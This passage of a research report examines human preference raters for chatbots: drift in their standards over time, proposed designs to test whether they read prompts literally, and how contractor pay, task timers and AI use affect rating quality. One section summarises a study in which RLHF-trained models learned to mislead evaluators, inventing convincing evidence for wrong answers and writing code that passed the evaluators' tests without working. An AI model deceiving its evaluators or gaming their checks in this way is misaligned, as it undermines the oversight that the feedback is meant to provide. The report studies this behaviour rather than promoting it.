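Repeating old items solves this problem. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) describe a common practice called trend scoring, in which raters re-score responses from an earlier occasion, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Researchers may choose equal numbers of responses from each score category or match the original mix of scores. A company checking for literal reading would do better to deliberately choose cases where intent and literal wording conflict, as it would for gold items.

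### Drift over days and years

Congdon and McQueen (2000) examined the scores that 16 raters gave 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. According to Park, they found significant differences in severity between raters and in the same rater from day to day. Other studies Park reviews found changes in severity among people judging dramatic performances over a month and clinical skills over three months.

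Raters can also drift without becoming harsher or more lenient. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analyzed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. As scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed, and others changed how they used the scale's categories. *Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* explains that Myford and Wolfe's method estimates each rater's severity at each stage but cannot identify what causes the drift.

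Essays on the AP English Literature and Composition exam normally get only one rating, so there is usually no second score to compare it with. For *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007), a panel of experienced raters agreed on scores for a set of benchmark essays, and the researchers gave copies to the other raters during the real scoring. OpenAI could have used benchmark comparisons in the same way for InstructGPT, where most comparisons had only one rater.

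Gradual changes in accuracy are hard to detect even with a suitable model. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested their method on simulated raters. It was fairly good at identifying raters who drifted toward the middle or the ends of the scale, particularly when the change was at least moderate. It detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large. Park notes a criticism that the simulations were unrealistic because each included only one pattern of drift, so drift might be even harder to detect in real scoring.

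A rater's past severity is a poor guide to their later severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters on a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their individual severity and consistency were not stable. Park also describes a study of clinical exams by Harik and colleagues (2009), in which correcting scores for each rater's severity worked when the severity estimates were one or two months old. Corrections based on estimates five or six months old were ineffective or made the scores worse. A company that tests how literally new raters read guidance should probably not rely on the result half a year later.

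Training and feedback reduce drift only partly. In one study Park reviews, raters received feedback on their severity every half day and still drifted. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that raters moved toward the average over five periods. Their planned comparison of raters with and without feedback failed, probably because the table leaders who supervised the raters let the two conditions mix.

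The effect of moving toward the average depends on where the average is. If most of a team reads conflict cases literally, raters who began by reading for intent could become more literal as they adjusted to their colleagues. This is a guess, because Hoskens and Wilson measured severity, and their raters worked at shared tables while many contractors work alone.

Drift can also be too small to matter. Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores tests, reports that its raters became slightly more severe on short answers in English, while essay scoring became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company was studying its own scoring, but in Park's simulations, changes in severity also had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into quality levels. Changes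 in how well raters distinguished good essays from bad ones had a larger effect.

### Why severity can cancel out in comparisons

Severity should matter even less when raters choose between two responses. Suppose one response has a quality of 1.5 logits and the other 1.0, and the rater becomes 0.6 logits harsher toward both. The scores fall to 0.9 and 0.4, but the first response still leads by 0.5. A rater who becomes more literal shifts the two scores by different amounts, which can change the winner. A company's raters could therefore remain equally severe while their preferences become more literal.

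The essay model could be adapted to measure this. For a conflict case, it might become

log(chance of the intended response / chance of the literal response) = clarity of the purpose − literalness

"Clarity" is how strongly the prompt and its context favor the intended response, and "literalness" replaces the rater's severity. A rater who chose the intended response in 69 of 100 conflict cases in week 1 and in 55 of the same cases in week 8 would have become 0.60 logits more literal, by the same calculation as before.

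A tired rater who had started guessing would also fall from 69% toward 50%, so the company would need to repeat ordinary comparisons too. If the rater still did well on those, guessing would be a less likely explanation.

### Standards that change during grading

A rater's standard can also change for good reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners grade language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

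Raters judging intent may also change their standards as they see more requests. When someone sick of spam asks how to delete an email account, a new rater might prefer a response about spam filters. After reading 30 similar requests, the rater might decide that people who ask to delete an account usually mean it. The later choices would look more literal, but they could match what users want better.

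The practitioners were setting their own standard, whereas a contractor is supposed to apply the company's. If each contractor revises the standard privately, their ratings will become inconsistent even if every revision is sensible. The company could instead ask raters to report cases where the standard seems to need revising. It could then amend the guidelines itself and have raters judge the earlier items again. That way, it would know the guidance had changed and could apply the change to everyone.

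Raters can make these revisions together by discussing their disagreements. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded model responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements and then coded again. The researchers compared both rounds with the answers of three experts. This design measures improvement after training, not drift in ordinary work. It also had no group that skipped the workshop, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of a second attempt.

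### Giving raters the same items again

A few studies have measured how often people repeat their own labels, but on tasks that don't involve choosing between a literal response and an intended one. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labeled the topics of news articles twice, the second time without seeing the earlier labels. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *Rating Roulette* (2025) cites a study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) of how time and working in a second language affect people's agreement with their own hate-speech labels.

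Low self-agreement doesn't by itself show drift. Suppose a rater judges the same conflict cases twice, with a 70% chance of choosing the intended response each time, independent of the earlier answer. The rater will give the same answer both times in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). The answer will switch from intended to literal in 21% and from literal to intended in another 21%, so these changes balance out and the rater's standard stays the same.

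A test for drift should therefore count the switches in each direction. If a rater judges 40 conflict cases twice, 14 switches to the literal response and 4 to the intended one would be reasonable evidence of drift, since chance would produce an imbalance at least that large only about 3% of the time. Detecting smaller changes requires many raters, because one rater could easily fall from 70% to 60% on 40 cases by luck. Across 30 raters, the margin of error on that change would be about 4 points if every judgment were independent, and somewhat wider in practice because the raters share the same cases.

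Raters might also remember the cases. To check for this, a company could randomly split 80 conflict cases into two sets. In week 1, a random half of the raters would judge one set and the rest would judge the other. In week 8, all of them would judge both sets, mixed into ordinary work with no feedback on the answers. The guidelines would have to stay the same throughout.

| Comparison | What it would help to show |
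| --- | --- |
| The same raters on the same cases, weeks 1 and 8 | Whether individuals changed, though memory could affect the result |
| One half's week 1 answers and the other half's week 8 answers, on cases new to both | Whether raters changed, without the effect of memory |
| New and experienced raters on the same cases in week 8 | Whether experience makes raters more literal |
| The same raters on ordinary comparisons, weeks 1 and 8 | Whether raters simply became less careful |

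New raters may differ from experienced ones in ways unrelated to practice. The company could reduce this problem by accepting all candidates at once and choosing at random who starts in week 1 and who starts in week 8. It would also need to report who left in between. If raters who read for intent were more likely to quit, the remaining team would be more literal even if no individual rater had changed.

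Eight weeks may be too short, since the clinical exam study found that severity estimates still worked after a month or two but not after five or six months. A third round at six months would test for slower change. If new raters were as literal as experienced ones, the company should look first at its guidelines and how it selects raters. If only the experienced raters had become literal, regular practice on conflict cases would be a better remedy to try.

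## Pay, task timers and working conditions

Many contractor raters say they have too little time to do their work accurately, and some lose pay if they take longer. This could lead them to judge responses by the literal words of a request, if that is quicker than working out what the user meant. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Researchers have varied pay or time on simpler tasks, such as proofreading, and the results depend heavily on the task.

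### A union's survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is one of the most detailed accounts of this work in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, released it with the advocacy group TechEquity in September 2025. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

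The researchers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey through social media and worker networks. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages describe these 160 people and not the whole workforce. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and included writers and content moderators as well as raters. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

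| Condition | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Had to meet target times for tasks | 69% |
| Received no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Found their training ineffective | 36% |
| Had lost access to work through a suspension | 31% |
| Received no pay for training | 26% |

Unpaid training gives raters a reason to skim the guidelines. At two minutes a page, Apple's leaked 170-page guidelines would take almost six hours to read. A rater who skims them may learn the rating scale but miss the instruction to put intent first.

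Among respondents with target times, more than half said the targets were often too short for them to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said that the vendor may allow five minutes to check a three-hour video, and that it pays for only five minutes if the check takes ten. Under that rule, an hourly wage works like a fee per task, so a rater on $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7 an hour.

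A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described projects that allowed five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired at its time limit and the worker wasn't paid for it. OpenAI's WebGPT raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers.

More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the target time was too short. This could make the remaining ratings more accurate, but it could also leave a company with fewer ratings on long or puzzling requests, where the user's purpose may be hardest to find.

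Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus at $14 an hour, said raters rank two sets of results by how well they meet the user's needs and by page quality. Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini chatbot to skip answers that required expertise they lacked. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows nothing about tax can check whether an answer has the five bullet points the user requested, but probably can't judge whether it solves the user's tax problem.

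Poor instructions may matter as much as the timers. One AI fact checker described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to be 97% accurate, using documents that did not cover the range of responses they saw. The researchers in OpenAI's 2020 summary project agreed with each other only 73% of the time before discussing their choices. The GlobalLogic target would be unrealistic for a task like that unless most test items had obvious answers.

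### Shrinking time limits at Mercor

Pay varies widely. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that vendors recruit some specialists at $100 an hour or more, and bianet reports rates of $150 and above. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

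Even well-paid data workers may not get enough time for their tasks. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for "You Could Be Next", a March 2026 article in The Verge and New York Magazine. Nearly all said that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. 凤凰网's feature on Mercor is a Chinese translation of this article.

One of them, a screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Chris, had his work timed to the second by software that could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. He had seen colleagues disappear after saying that a task had taken too long. He began turning the timer off while he read instructions, and when he exceeded the limit, he finished the task unpaid. A company that looked only at his recorded times would have concluded that the limit was long enough.

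Companies told Dzieza that they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. It may do both, but it also gives workers a reason to hide the time they spend thinking.

Work can also stop without warning. In November 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta with thousands of contractors, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Mercor blamed changes in the project's scope. According to the website AI Productivity, it said the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours.

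Longreads (2026) excerpts an essay by Fowler, a screenwriter who went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies said much the same. Such rapid turnover leaves little time to learn any one set of guidelines. OpenAI's 2020 summary project suggests that judging intent might improve with practice and feedback. If so, frequent closures could make ratings worse even where pay is good and time limits are generous.

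### Experiments on pay

In an experiment on pay in online work, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers who received more per task chose to do more tasks but did not do them any better. Afterward, workers said fair pay would have been higher than what they got, and the figure they named rose with their actual pay. Those on higher rates may therefore not have felt better paid, which could explain why they tried no harder.

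Later work found exceptions. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues had 1,000 MTurk workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 added spelling errors. Everyone received 50 cents. One group could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, a second group got the extra dollar regardless, and a third got no bonus. The bonus groups each found an average of 1.3 more errors than the third group. These differences were only just statistically significant.

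The researchers also guaranteed half of the workers payment if they found at least one error. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of errors found by 1.5. Without it, workers apparently tried harder because they feared that the researchers would reject poor work. This suggests that insecure work doesn't always make people careless. A rater who fears suspension may make more effort, but if the standards are unclear, they will put that effort into whatever they think a reviewer will check. It is easier for a reviewer to point to a broken word limit than to prove that a rater misread the user's purpose.

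Ho and colleagues then tested a bonus for accuracy on three other tasks. It helped people spot differences between pairs of images, but made no significant difference when they transcribed handwriting or short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Workers who took longer did better at proofreading and spotting differences, but not at the two transcription tasks. The researchers concluded that bonuses help only where extra effort improves the result. Transcribers already got about 95% of the handwritten words right, leaving little room to improve. They got only about 75% of the spoken words right, but listening harder may not help someone who can't understand the accent.

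Extra effort may or may not help raters judge intent. A second reading would help a rater who overlooked a clue in the third paragraph of a prompt, but a rater who doesn't know that July is winter in Sydney may have no reason to look it up, however good the pay. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate to see whether people who spend longer do better. An AI company could do this with cases where intent and literal wording conflict, before deciding whether to spend money on bonuses or clearer guidance.

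Bonus size also mattered in proofreading, where five cents had little or no effect and each extra dollar went with about 1.4 more errors found. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a bonus had no effect by itself, but changing it between two similar tasks did. Workers did better on the second task if their bonus had gone up and worse if it had gone down. If wages work the same way, a cut like the one from $21 to $16 could do more harm than paying $16 from the start. This is uncertain because the experiment varied small bonuses on short tasks.

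In an experiment closer to rating work, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw, compared social and financial incentives for MTurk workers. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Two schemes raised this by almost half an answer, according to the researchers' summary in *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (Boing Boing, 2011). One reduced workers' pay when they disagreed with others, and the other tied pay to how well they predicted others' answers.

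Rewarding agreement worked there because the questions had correct answers that most careful workers would reach. It could backfire when intent and literal wording conflict, just as a consensus check could.

The later review *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* lists several studies in which higher pay improved work that requesters could check for accuracy. No published experiment appears to have varied pay for people comparing chatbot responses, so pay's effect on preference ratings is unknown.

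### Time limits on judging

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to judge whether a document was relevant to a search topic, then compared their judgments with those of expert assessors. Workers with a time limit did better overall than workers without one, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's thesis that includes this work, suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers.

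Such a task normally gives the worker a description of what the searcher needs, so the worker has to find matching material in the document but doesn't have to infer an unstated purpose. The result is better evidence about raters who already know what the user wants than about raters who have to work it out.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set much harder tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to read a passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They then judged which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most people must therefore have skimmed or searched for key phrases.

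In the other task, ten college students had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a coding problem. They could write tests and run the program. In both tasks, people judged a model's output before and after further training on real or simulated human feedback. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

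| Task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks but became better at persuading people. On the reading questions, they learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged 58.5% of the reading answers incorrectly, which is worse than guessing, even though they earned $3 for a correct judgment and only $1.50 for an incorrect one.

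The study does not show that the time limit caused these mistakes, because everyone had the same limit before and after training. With an hour per passage, people might have caught most of the false arguments or still believed many of them. People used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, so they did not simply put in less effort after training.

In a pilot of the programming task, evaluators relied on quick checks, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model wrote some programs that passed every test the evaluators devised but still failed to solve the problem. Similarly, if raters judged mainly by wording and reliably rewarded answers that met every stated requirement, a model could learn to meet the requirements without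 helping the user.

Each study's timing applies to one task, so neither supports a general rule about time limits. In one, half a minute was enough to judge a document against a stated need. In the other, three minutes was only a fifth of the time needed to read a long passage once. A five-minute timer could be more than enough for two short answers about packing for Sydney but far too short for two long research reports.

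### Raters who use AI

Some contractors under pressure hand part of the work to a chatbot. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose job was to write requests that AI models would fail. Mercor cut the time she was allowed per task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her requests so that the chatbots couldn't answer them.

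Cox (2026) reported in September, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Neither Mercor nor OpenAI appears to have published the number of people removed, which would in any case exclude those who used AI without being caught.

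To detect AI use, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The first two signs appear in written explanations but not when a rater only chooses between two responses. Speed is hard to rely on because the same industry sets tight time limits. Internal instructions told reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since that would make AI use easier to hide. An honest rater who works fast may therefore never find out what looked suspicious.

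Agreement rates would rise very little if some raters let a chatbot choose for them. Suppose 20% of raters used the same chatbot, and it always gave the same answer to the same comparison. Only 4% of pairs of raters would both be using it. If every other pair agreed 73% of the time, the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

It is unclear whether these raters' choices would be more literal. A chatbot may catch the traveler's wrong month for a Sydney summer, which a tired rater would miss. But it would not have the company's rules about intent unless the rater also pasted in the guidelines, which are usually confidential. The company would also get a chatbot's judgment instead of the human judgment it pays for.

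Other contractors stop trying altogether. One told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A consensus check should catch both fairly easily, since someone who picks the worst response will match other raters even less often than someone who guesses.

### From pressure to literal ratings

The argument that low pay and short timers make ratings more literal has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

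| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Many raters have low pay or short time limits | Workers at several vendors report this, but there is no reliable figure for the industry |
| These conditions reduce the care they give each item | Some support from workers' accounts and from experiments on proofreading and spotting differences |
| Checking the wording takes less time than judging the purpose | Mixed results from psychology, none from rating work |
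| Hurried raters choose this shortcut over others | OpenAI suspected a similar shortcut in 2019, but nobody has tested it directly |
| Quality checks miss the resulting ratings | Likely from the arithmetic of ordinary gold items and consensus checks, but no field data |

The second step has exceptions, since Chris responded to a short time limit by working unpaid instead of taking less care. The third step is doubtful because time pressure made people less literal when they judged broken rules, although it made them read the word "some" more literally.

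The fourth step looks weakest because raters can save time in ways other than judging literally. They can pick the longer answer, the more confident one or the one on the left, skip the task, or ask a chatbot. *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks* (Maddalena, Roitero and Demartini, 2020) found that experienced workers often use shortcuts to finish faster and raise their hourly earnings. These include keyboard shortcuts, which don't change how anyone judges. Low pay and short timers could easily make ratings worse without making them more literal.

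A company could test this argument by randomly giving some raters five minutes per comparison and others 15, with half of each group paid by the task and half by the hour. All would judge the same 20 cases in which intent and literal wording conflict, mixed with ordinary comparisons. If the short limit made raters more literal, they would choose the intended response less often in the conflict cases, and their accuracy on ordinary comparisons would fall by less. If accuracy fell equally on both, general carelessness would be a better explanation. With 50 raters at each time limit, the margin of error on the difference in conflict-case accuracy between the two groups would be about 4 points if every judgment were independent, but wider in practice because some raters are more literal than others.
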